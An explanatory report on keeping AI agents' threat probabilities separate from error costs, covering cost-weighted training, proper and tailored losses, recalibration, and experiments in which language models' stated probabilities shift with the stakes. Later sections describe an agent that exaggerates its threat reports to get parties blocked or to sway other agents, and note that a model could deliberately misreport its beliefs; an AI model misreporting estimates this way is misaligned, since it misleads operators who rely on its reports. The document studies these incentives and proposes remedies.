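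They studied tasks with many classes and didn't examine interactive settings or changes in the data after training. For tasks with only two classes, such as hostile or harmless, they report that earlier work found statistically significant but economically small effects in the same direction. The network agent would probably make similar decisions with or without the weights, so the stronger reason to leave them out is that its estimates remain usable for other purposes.

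### Fraud, marketing and credit

Costs often vary from case to case. A bank that misses a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment. If every investigation costs 10, the bank should investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds 10 divided by the amount. The threshold is 5% for a payment of 200 and 1% for a payment of 1,000.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (2022), compared ways of handling such costs on nine public datasets about fraud, direct marketing, lost customers and credit. They trained three types of model, each with three losses: ordinary log loss, a loss that weighted each example by the cost of getting it wrong, and the expected cost itself. They then tried nine ways of setting the threshold. The table shows average savings, where 0 means no better than treating every case alike and 1 means no mistakes.

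| Model | Training loss | 50% threshold | Threshold from each case's costs | The same, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Log loss | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted log loss | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Log loss | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Weighted log loss | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
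| Neural network | Expected cost | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Gradient boosting | Log loss | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Gradient boosting | Weighted log loss | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gradient boosting | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Unweighted models with cost-based thresholds had the highest savings, 0.41. A cost-weighted neural network with a 50% threshold was almost as good, at 0.40, much as the accurate and inflating agents tie. The choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of loss function. Unweighted models with a 50% threshold saved very little because they ignored costs. Cost-weighted neural networks with cost-based thresholds also did badly because they counted the costs twice.

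Some engineers set the threshold at the rare class's share of the data, without looking at costs. With unweighted models, this threshold saved only 0.09 for logistic regression, 0.20 for neural networks and 0.32 for gradient boosting.

The choice of loss function affected the probabilities much more than the best achievable savings. The average squared error of the scores was 0.07 for the unweighted models, 0.13 to 0.16 for the weighted ones and 0.19 to 0.24 for those trained on expected cost. Expected cost is linear in the score, so the best score is always 0 or 1. Such a score shows which action has the lower expected cost but not how likely the threat is. After recalibration, every model's error was 0.07 or 0.08.

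### Models too simple to be accurate everywhere

Vanderschueren and colleagues found that only logistic regression, the simplest model they tested, had higher best savings when costs were included in training (0.38, up from 0.36). A small example shows how a model's limited capacity can create a difference between cost-weighted and ordinary training that no threshold can remove.

Suppose the network agent now faces 10,000 parties of three kinds, and a miss is still 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

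| Kind of party | Number | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 8,000 | 80 (1%) |
| Unregistered, without a known attack tool | 1,500 | 150 (10%) |
| Unregistered, with a known attack tool | 500 | 400 (80%) |

The agent's model is so small that it can use only one yes-or-no feature of each party. Unweighted training results in a model that uses the attack tool, because this gives an average log loss of 0.133, compared with 0.162 for registration. The model then assigns all 9,500 parties without the tool a 2.4% probability of attacking, which is below the 5% threshold, so the agent lets them all through. It loses 4,470, of which 4,370 comes from 230 misses. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the agent can stop those attackers only by blocking everyone, which loses 9,370.

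With a weight of 19 on hostile parties, the average loss is 0.909 for the attack-tool question and 0.858 for the registration question. Weighted training therefore produces a model that uses the registration question. The agent blocks every unregistered party and loses only 2,970. An agent with a model that could use both questions would also lose 2,970, even if the model were trained without weights.

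Cost-weighted training makes sense when a model can learn only some of what matters, but less so as models become more flexible. The same trade-off may have applied to the evolution of small brains, although a coarse model with accurate averages would have served an animal just as well if it grouped cases in the right way.

### Proper losses that concentrate on the threshold

Weighted training selected the right question in the example, but its scores are far too high. It gives registered parties 16% and unregistered ones 88%, when the true frequencies are 1% and 27.5%. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) describes a way to choose the right question without inflating the scores.

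The argument starts from a theorem that every proper loss is a weighted sum of simpler penalties, one for each threshold $c$. The penalty at threshold $c$ is $c$ for each false alarm and $1-c$ for each miss. Log loss gives threshold $c$ a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, which is about 101 at 1% but only 4 at 50%, so it depends heavily on extreme probabilities. Squared loss weights all thresholds equally.

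An engineer who knows the action threshold can give most of the weight to thresholds close to it. Buja and colleagues suggest the weights

$$\omega(c)=c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$$

with $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ equal to the action threshold. For a threshold of 5%, $\alpha$ could be 5 and $\beta$ could be 95, and larger values in the same proportion would concentrate the weight more tightly. The result is a *tailored* loss. It is still proper, so a model never lowers its expected loss by reporting a false probability. If it is concentrated tightly enough around 5%, the small model will choose the registration question and report 1% and 27.5%.

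Buja and colleagues illustrate the benefit with artificial data shaped like a spiral staircase. The lines along which the true probability is constant, such as 30% or 50%, are straight but fan out from a corner. A linear model's probability lines are all parallel, so it can't match them all. Fitting the model with log loss produced a 30% line almost parallel to the true 50% line. Fitting it with a loss tailored to 30% produced the correct 30% line.

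They also tested a tailored loss on medical records of 724 people, some with diabetes, using hundreds of random splits into training and test data. They tailored the loss to a threshold of 90%, which suits a decision where false alarms are worse than misses. The tailored model did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression at a threshold of 95%. At 90% the improvement was borderline, and at 50% the tailored model was marginally worse.

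Tailored losses have two drawbacks. Training can be less reliable, because log loss gives logistic regression a single minimum and a tailored loss may not. Greater accuracy near one threshold may also come with lower accuracy elsewhere. For example, the 27.5% for unregistered parties is correct as an average, but it mixes parties at 10% with parties at 80%, so it is a poor guide to which ones the operator should accuse in public. Buja and colleagues expect flexible models to gain less from tailoring, since they have less need to give up accuracy in one place to improve it in another.

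### Decision-focused learning

Some decisions involve many options, such as choosing a delivery route from predicted travel times. Engineers usually train a model to predict the times first, then search for the best route. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) points out that the standard loss for the predictions doesn't depend on the routing problem. A ten-minute error on a road that no sensible route would use counts as much as a ten-minute error that leads to a worse route. *Decision-focused learning* instead trains the model on the cost of the decisions that follow from its predictions.

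Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that decision-focused training has an advantage when a model is *misspecified*, which means that no setting of its parameters matches the real world. They also prove that estimating first can be better when the model is nearly correct. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that, with a correctly specified model and enough data, estimating first gives a better distribution of losses as a whole, not only a better average. These results agree with the one-question example, in which weights helped only because the model was too small.

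Decision-focused training can also take a lot of computation. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* that it often requires solving the decision problem repeatedly during training. This adds little computation when the decision is whether to block something or let it through, but a lot when it involves planning thousands of routes.

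Besides capacity, the benefit of weighting examples by their individual costs may depend on how well a model can predict those costs from its inputs, as *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) suggests. In its experiments, weighting reduced the cost of errors by 14.5% on one real dataset, increased it by 6.6% on another and made almost no difference on two more. It reduced the cost by 20% on an artificial dataset where the inputs clearly indicated how costly an error would be.

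One of its results doesn't fit the capacity explanation well. On a dataset of species photographs, weights made results worse when the researchers trained only on top of fixed image features, and better when they let the features change. If limited capacity alone explained the effect of weights, the opposite should have happened, because the model with fixed features was less flexible.

### When moving the threshold fails

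A threshold of 5% is correct only if a score of 5% corresponds to a 5% chance of a threat. If the scores are miscalibrated, even a correctly calculated threshold can produce bad decisions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) measures how bad they are using *regret*, the extra expected loss compared with decisions based on the true probabilities, and splits it into two parts.

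The first part comes from miscalibration. Suppose parties that score $s$ are actually hostile with frequency $f$, and the correct threshold is $t$. If the score leads to a different decision from the one $f$ would lead to, the regret per party is

$$(C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}})\,|f-t|$$

and otherwise it is zero. For example, if parties that score 3% are hostile 10% of the time, the network agent lets them through when it should block them. Its regret is $20\times 0.05$, or 1 per party. But if the agent scores them at 30%, it blocks them as it should, and the miscalibration does no harm to this decision.

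Recalibration removes all of this part of the regret if there is enough data to estimate the frequencies. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating the scores and then applying the cost-based threshold is the best rule for anyone who has only the scores. When higher scores always go with higher frequencies, an engineer can get the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and moving the threshold to the score at which the observed frequency reaches 5%. Both methods need the same data, but moving the threshold leaves misleading numbers in the log, so recalibration is better if anyone else will read them.

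The second part of the regret comes from treating different cases alike. Suppose a calibrated agent gives every party in a large group a 10% chance of being hostile, but it could have used the available evidence to separate the half with a 1% chance from the half with a 19% chance. The agent blocks them all and loses 0.90 per party on average. With the better estimates, it would let the first half through, block the second, and lose 0.50 per party on average. Recalibration can't recover the 0.40 difference, because every party in the group has the same score.

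The size of this second part depends on how much the true probabilities vary within the group. If their variance is $V$, the regret per party is at most

$$\frac{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}{2}\left(\sqrt{V+(f-t)^2}-|f-t|\right)$$

which is 0.53 in this example. The limit is highest when the group's average is right at the threshold, since a small difference between two parties can then put them on opposite sides of it. When the average is far from the threshold, even large differences may not change any decisions. An engineer can use this to decide whether a model needs only recalibration or further training.

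Perez-Lebel and colleagues tried this on hate-speech detection, with six existing language models, 14 datasets and thresholds from 1% to 99%. Their estimate of the first part explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved decisions. Standard measures of calibration error predicted this improvement very poorly, because they also include errors that don't change a decision. The two parts together explained 83% of the variation in how much the models gained from retraining their last layer.

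Isotonic regression led to better decisions than four other recalibration methods, some of them much newer, and was at least ten times as fast. Further training did better still, but one version took ten million times as much computing time. More elaborate recalibration therefore does not seem worth the effort. Once the scores are calibrated, an engineer who needs better decisions should try to separate cases that the model has wrongly grouped together.

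Moving the threshold can also fail when threats have become more or less common since training. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows how to adjust for both the new base rate and the costs. The method multiplies the odds in each score by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones, then applies the usual cost-based threshold.

In the original network, 1% of parties were hostile, and the odds that a party was hostile were 1:209 if it didn't ask for credentials. Suppose an attack campaign raises the base rate to 20%. The base-rate odds rise from 1:99 to 1:4, a factor of 24.75, so parties that don't ask for credentials now have about an 11% chance of being hostile. An agent that makes this correction blocks everyone and loses 8,000 per 10,000 parties. An agent that keeps its old scores still lets those parties through and loses 17,500. The inflating agent also loses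 17,500, because it still scores them at 8% and blocks only above 50%.

The correction assumes that hostile and harmless parties still behave as they did before and only their relative numbers have changed. If attackers learn to stop asking for credentials, the old likelihood ratios are wrong too, and adjusting for the base rate won't fix them. The operator then needs new examples with known outcomes, whichever way the agent was trained.

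## Do learning agents and language models keep probabilities apart from stakes?

Learning agents and language models often fail to keep probabilities apart from stakes. An agent trained only on rewards may have no probability estimate separate from the stakes. Language models can state a probability, but in some 2026 experiments it changed when only the stakes changed, and not consistently towards greater danger.

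### Learning from asymmetric rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. If engineers train the network agent this way, with its usual losses as penalties, it will learn to block parties that ask for credentials. But the reward depends only on the agent's actions, so any internal process that leads to the same blocking receives the same reward.

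The caution can therefore end up in different parts of the agent. Some agents learn a *policy*, a rule that maps situations to actions, and the agent in this example might learn just the rule "block parties that ask". Others learn *values*, the average reward to expect from each action. For a party that asks, the value of blocking is −0.90 and the value of letting it through is −1.90. The −1.90 combines a 10% chance of hostility with a penalty of 19, but a 38% chance and a penalty of 5 would give the same number. A large neural network may also contain something like a threat estimate in its inner layers. If later layers compare that estimate with a fixed cut-off, training can make the agent more cautious by inflating the estimate.

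Alternatively, an agent can learn a predictive model from observed outcomes and apply the penalties for errors only when it plans. The difference matters when the penalties change, for example when hourly backups reduce the penalty for a miss from 19 to 4.

| What the agent has learned about parties that ask | What it does after the change |
|---|---|
| A policy: block them | Keeps blocking until new rewards change the habit |
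| Values: −0.90 for blocking, −1.90 for letting through | Keeps blocking until it learns new values |
| A predictive model: 10% are hostile | Works out that letting them through now costs 0.40 on average, and does so at once |

The agent that learned values may never correct itself, because it always blocks these parties. It would receive the smaller penalty only if it sometimes let them through.

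A predictive model keeps this advantage only if later training preserves its probabilities. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) argues that training on people's preferences can distort them. It measures the distortion by applying the same threshold to the model's probabilities and to the true ones, then comparing the resulting decisions. Engineers who keep a threshold they set before such training may get different behaviour afterwards.

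### Why behaviour can't reveal both beliefs and preferences

An outsider who sees only which parties an agent blocks can't tell whether its threat beliefs are biased or calibrated. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a *reward function*, which specifies its goals, and a *planner*, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. They prove more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

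The network agent's record could equally have come from an agent that dislikes intrusions and plans well, one that has no goals and blocks by reflex, or one that values blocking these particular parties for its own sake. It could also have come from an agent that wants intrusions but always picks the action that serves its goals worst.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the reflex explanation does little more than restate the behaviour and so is among the simplest available. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost no complexity, yet it produces the opposite account of what the agent wants. This part of the argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human goals and biases would be more complicated than these degenerate ones.

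Armstrong and Mindermann don't mention threat beliefs in their theorem, but a false belief about danger would count as part of the planner. Watching the agent in more environments wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Researchers who run experiments on people get further because they assume that participants prefer more money to less, and Richens and colleagues can recover probabilities from an agent's choices because they assume it is competent at the goals they set. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions* and conclude that they are always necessary. Engineers have one advantage over psychologists because they can look inside the agent.

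### Stated, token and internal probabilities

A language model can yield several probabilities for the same claim. Its *stated probability* is the number it writes when someone asks for one. Its *token probability* is the probability it assigned to the words of an answer as it produced them. Researchers can also get one by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts an outcome from the model's internal activity.

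These numbers can differ widely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared them in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after reinforcement learning on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The training rewarded only correct answers. The table shows how well each number predicted whether an answer was right.

| Source of the probability | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one | Calibration error on the training task | Calibration error on six other datasets |
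|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 50% | 37 points | 46 points |
| Token | 72% | 36 points | 42 points |
| Probe | 55% | 10 points | 38 points |

For this model, "the probability it assigns" is ambiguous, because it could mean the stated probability, the token probability or the probe's estimate. The stated probabilities ranked answers no better than chance. The token probabilities ranked them best but were far too high. Damani and colleagues attribute the high values to the model settling on an answer while reasoning, so that it gives the words a probability near 1 by the time it writes them. The probe was fairly well calibrated on the training task but lost most of that accuracy on other tasks.

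Another drawback of probes as evidence about beliefs is that researchers must train them on cases with known outcomes, so a probe's reading may include information from those cases as well as from the model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* and propose a test that uses only the model's outputs. If a stated probability contains everything the model used to judge the outcome, knowing the model's choice of action should not improve a prediction based on that probability. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, across four medical tasks.

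All the models failed the test on every task, so their actions reflected information that their stated probabilities left out. The gap was modest for the stronger models. Adding the action reduced prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The test requires no assumption about the model's preferences, but a sophisticated model could pass it while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

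### Scoring that rewards guessing

The way developers score answers can discourage models from acting on their uncertainty. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models continue to state plausible falsehoods after training meant to reduce them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give the date only if it knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

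They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for false statements won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. One remedy is to state a penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and a refusal earns 0, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. This is the ordinary action threshold in another form. Refusing is the cautious action, a wrong answer is a miss, and refusing a question the model would have got right is a false alarm. Raising the penalty should make the model refuse more often without making it less confident in its answers.

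### Adding a scoring term to the reward

Developers can also train the confidence directly. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and subtracted a squared penalty from the reward for being right:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - (q-\text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best to choose the answer most likely to be right and to report its confidence honestly.

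Not every strictly proper loss works here. If log loss replaced the squared penalty, a model that honestly stated a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. An honest attempt would have a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right were above about 65%. The squared penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

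On the task used for training, the added term reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence from 37 points to 3, while accuracy barely changed (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On the six other datasets, the error fell from 46 points to 21. But a model whose confidence is still off by 21 points on unfamiliar questions can't reliably apply a 5% threshold. Later work has built on the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the same two terms in its reward, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based only on the squared penalty with one based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

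The same approach could train an agent's threat estimates, with "hostile" in place of "correct" and a separate penalty for the harm its action causes. But, as with people paid for accuracy, this works only if the stated number has no other consequences. Suppose engineers connect it to a filter that blocks any party rated above 50%, and a party has a 10% chance of being hostile. Reporting 10% brings an expected squared penalty of 0.09, and letting the party through adds an expected loss of 1.90, for a total of 1.99. Reporting 51% raises the squared penalty to 0.26 but gets the party blocked, which has an expected loss of only 0.90, for a total of 1.16. Training would therefore push the agent to exaggerate threats, despite the squared penalty.

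### When models answer, refuse or guess

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models refuse more questions as the penalty for a mistake rises. The six models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each question had four options, and the prompt stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, a model should have answered only if it was at least 89% confident. Even random guessing was worthwhile when a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1.

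In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of a set of graduate-level science questions. They also refused some questions when guessing would have raised their expected score.

When Wu and colleagues replaced the science questions with a plain gamble for the same points, the models refused the hopeless bet 93% to 99% of the time, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain why they chose badly on the science questions. They could work out the best choice when that was the whole task, but usually didn't when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence.

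Models scored higher when separate prompts asked for the answer, the confidence in it, and the decision. On the science questions with a penalty of 8, the average score rose from −3.47 with a single prompt to −1.31 with separate prompts. Listing the same steps within one prompt raised it only to −3.43. Two reasoning models from early 2025 also improved with separate prompts, o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23. All of these scores are still below the 0 that a program would get by refusing every question.

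Wang, Zhou and colleagues (January 2026) found similar trouble in newer models. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, they raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, and neither the models' stated confidence nor their refusal rate changed much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini made the choice its own confidence implied only 26% of the time when the penalty was 10 points or more, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Telling the models explicitly to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

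When Wang and colleagues had a program apply the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, all the scores improved. They conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. On the hardest questions, though, the ten models were far too confident. Their average confidence ranged from 51% to 94%, and their calibration errors from 47 to 85 points. Their confidence stayed steady as the stakes rose.

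### Changing only the stakes

A more direct test gives a model the same evidence twice and changes only the stakes. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues ran this test on models that review computer code in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (July 2026). Each model read a proposed fix (a patch), stated the probability that the patch would fail its tests, and accepted or rejected it. One version of the prompt treated accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one as equally serious errors, and set the threshold for rejection at a 50% probability of failure. The other treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, and set the threshold at 9.1%.

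The same prompt can produce different answers, so the researchers also measured how much the probabilities varied between identical calls. In the table, the average shift comes from a separate set of 160 matched cases per model. Each loss is for a pair of patches, one good and one bad, using the higher penalty for accepting a bad patch. Rejecting both would give a loss of 1.

| Model | Average change in stated probability, in either direction | Change beyond ordinary variation | Average shift | Loss from the model's own decisions | Loss with probabilities stated under equal costs |
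|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 points | 2.0 (may be chance) | −6.8 points | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 points | 3.8 | +0.1 points | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 points | 6.8 | −7.9 points | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5/Codex | 15.3 points | 4.9 | −9.6 points | 3.74 | 1.08 |

Stated probabilities moved with the stakes in at least three of the four models, although most of the raw change was ordinary variation. When missing a bad patch became more costly, three models stated a lower probability of failure on average. Error management theory predicts a higher one, and the experiments in which people gave higher estimates for dangers they could still prevent would lead one to expect the same.

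These shifts led to bad decisions. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.74 means that it accepted at least 27% of the failing patches, even though the penalty for accepting one was ten times the penalty for rejecting a good patch. The errors came mostly from its probabilities, since its decisions matched what the threshold and its stated probability implied 97% of the time. Grok-4.3's decisions matched 98% of the time and Mistral-medium-3.5's 88% of the time. The last column shows the losses when a program applied the 9.1% threshold to the probabilities that the models had stated under equal penalties. The losses fell, but mainly because the program rejected nearly every patch. The probabilities stated under equal penalties were more stable, but not accurate enough to identify patches that were safe to accept.

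Kudum and colleagues varied the cost and the threshold printed in the prompt together, so they can't say which one changed the models' probabilities. The printed number clearly affected Mistral-medium-3.5. In one set of cases, the model stated the exact threshold as its probability 37 times out of 80, but it never did so in matched cases without that number in the prompt. Grok-4.3 and GPT-5.5 rarely copied the threshold, so copying can't fully explain the change in probabilities.

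Their results also suggest how to reconcile this experiment with the flat confidence that Wang and colleagues found. Grok-4.3's average probability hardly moved, but its answers on individual patches moved by more than ordinary variation can explain, some up and some down. An average can therefore stay flat even when many estimates change. The tasks also differed, and a model's confidence in its own answer may respond differently from its judgement of someone else's code.

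Smaller models were much less consistent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested three Gemma 4 models and three Qwen3.5 models in October 2026. They used 200 cases from 20 datasets, such as whether a student with failed courses would drop out. Each model first estimated the probability from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, it was also given one of five pairs of error costs and was asked for both a probability and a decision.

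Introducing the costs moved the estimates by 16 to 24 points beyond ordinary variation. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability the model had stated in the same response. The prompts never included the threshold, which may partly explain why these models applied their own estimates less reliably than the code reviewers did. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for the three most consistent models. The experiment compared estimates with and without a decision to make, so it doesn't show whether larger stakes move the estimates further, or whether the estimates move towards danger or away from it.

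The researchers then trained each model to repeat the estimate it had made when no stakes were given and to choose the action that followed from it. This reduced how much the estimates moved to between 2 and 12 points and made decisions more consistent, even on subjects absent from the training data. The models still had more difficulty when the stakes were presented in unfamiliar ways. Because the training targets came from the models' own estimates, not from real outcomes, a model could become perfectly consistent and still be wrong about the risk.

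Larger models can adjust their decisions well to how serious they are told each error is. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,248 written medical cases in July 2026 and asked whether each patient needed emergency care. Depending on the prompt, a missed emergency counted as anywhere from a hundredth to a hundred times as serious as an unnecessary referral. GPT-5.4's referrals closely followed these instructions, even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted theirs in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini hardly adjusted its referrals unless it reasoned first.

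The researchers inferred how seriously each model treated a missed emergency by comparing its referrals with probabilities it had stated in a separate conversation that didn't mention the stakes. This method assumes that mentioning the stakes wouldn't change those probabilities. If it did, the researchers would mistake a changed estimate for a changed threshold, the problem that McKay and Efferson identified in people. The code-review results are a good reason not to assume that language models' probabilities stay the same.

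### A test on judgements of hostility

The questions in these experiments were about quiz answers, code, students and patients. A model might respond differently when judging whether another agent is hostile, and researchers could test this by adapting the network example. They would show a model records of parties on a simulated network, knowing how many parties with each kind of record were hostile. The model would state the probability that a party was hostile, then block it or let it through. Matched prompts would differ only in the penalty for a miss, which would be either equal to the penalty for a false alarm or 19 times as large.

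Five kinds of model would give different results. The table assumes the evidence supports a 10% chance that one party is hostile and a 1% chance that another is.

| Kind of model | Stated probability for the 10% party, with equal costs | The same, with a miss 19 times as costly | What it does with the 10% party as the cost rises | What it does with the 1% party at the higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
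| Accurate estimate, threshold follows the costs | 10% | 10% | Lets it through, then blocks it | Lets it through |
| Estimate follows the costs, threshold stays at 50% | 10% | 68% | Lets it through, then blocks it | Lets it through |
| Estimate always inflated, threshold stays at 50% | 68% | 68% | Blocks it both times | Lets it through |
| Estimate and threshold both follow the costs | 10% | 68% | Lets it through, then blocks it | Blocks it |
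| Accurate estimate, ignores the costs | 10% | 10% | Lets it through both times | Lets it through |

The prompts should leave out the threshold so that models can't copy it. Researchers would also need to repeat identical prompts to measure ordinary variation, and change the stated base rate in others to check that the estimates change accordingly. Another version could describe the same parties as "faulty" instead of "hostile", with the same frequencies and costs. A higher estimate for "hostile" would be evidence of a bias specifically about other agents. A similar change of wording in Zurich did not reveal this bias in people.

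With an open model, researchers could also record token probabilities and train a probe on the model's internal activity. If the stated probability rose from 10% to 68% while the probe still indicated about 10%, the stakes would probably have changed the model's report but not its underlying estimate. They would first have to check the probe on prompts that mention stakes, because a probe that is accurate on one kind of prompt can be badly wrong on another.

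## How can an agent's threat estimates be kept honest?

The most reliable way to keep an agent's threat estimates honest is to train and score them separately from its decisions, keep a written table of how bad each type of error would be, and compare the estimates with what happens. The comparison is the hardest part because an agent that blocks every suspicious party rarely finds out whether it was right.

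### Accurate estimates and truthful reports

An agent's threat estimates are honest if the estimate it uses is accurate and it reports that same estimate. The table shows four agents judging a party with a 10% chance of being hostile.

| Agent | Estimate it uses | Estimate it reports | Accurate estimate? | Truthful report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent | 10% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Inflating agent | 68% | 68% | No | Yes |
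| Accurate agent that exaggerates to others | 10% | 68% | Yes | No |
| Inflating agent with a corrected log | 68% | 10% | No | No |

The inflating agent reports its estimate truthfully, but the estimate is wrong. The third agent knows the right figure and might exaggerate it to get other agents to block the party too. The last agent fails both tests, but it divides the odds by 19 before writing to its log, so anyone who reads the log gets the right number.

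Engineers can check an agent's threat reports against outcomes without determining what the agent really believes. Checking whether the reports are truthful is harder because it requires comparing them with the agent's internal activity. Removing the agent's reasons for misreporting is often easier.

### Four designs for the network agent

Engineers could build the network agent in at least four ways.

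| Design | What people and other agents can inspect | What must change when the costs change | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end agent: learns to block or let through from penalties of 1 and 19 | Its actions, and perhaps a probe's reading | The whole agent needs retraining | It may have no separate threat estimate, and it keeps its old caution |
| Cost-weighted estimator: trains with a weight of 19, then a formula removes the inflation | The raw score, the weight and the corrected probability | Only the threshold, if the correction works | Someone reads the raw score, or the formula corrects inflation that isn't there |
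| Plain estimator: trains on a strictly proper loss, with a separate cost table | The probability, the costs and the threshold | One entry in the table | A very simple model may group the wrong parties together |
| Tailored estimator: the same, but with a proper loss concentrated near 5% | The probability, the costs and the threshold | The table, and perhaps the estimator if the threshold moves far | Estimates far from 5% may be poor |

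When the end-to-end agent blocks something, another agent that learns of the block can't tell whether the chance of hostility was 6% or 96%, so it can't apply its own threshold. The cost-weighted estimator provides a probability, but correcting that probability for the weight works only if the weight had its full effect in training.

The plain estimator is the best default because when the penalties for errors change, the operator can edit the table without changing the estimate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues add that adjusting decisions after training suits models that are too expensive to retrain or available only through another company's service. The tailored estimator is worth considering when the model is too small to be accurate everywhere.

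*U-Calibration* (2023) describes a forecasting method that doesn't need to know how much users lose from each kind of mistake. For any user who acts on the forecasts, average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. But regret here is only the extra loss compared with repeating the best single action every time. The network operator's best single action is to let everyone through, which loses 1,900 per 10,000 parties, and the accurate agent already does much better than that. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) notes that users who find such guarantees too weak may prefer to train their own forecasters. The guarantee also assumes that someone sees every outcome.

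### Rewards that encourage exaggeration

An agent has a reason to distort the threat estimates it reports if its reward depends on the decisions they lead to. In the earlier example of a filter that blocks only above 50%, an agent penalised for misses does better by reporting 51% than by reporting its honest estimate of 10%, because the false report gets the party blocked.

Matching the filter's threshold to the penalties for both kinds of error would remove this incentive, but somebody could easily update one without the other, and they would no longer match. Rewarding only good decisions also gives the estimator no reason to be precise, since the party gets blocked whether the reported estimate is 10% or 99%.

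The remedy is to score the estimator only on accuracy, with a strictly proper loss, and to keep the results of decisions out of its reward. If engineers later train the whole agent on those results, they should hold the estimator fixed or recheck it afterwards.

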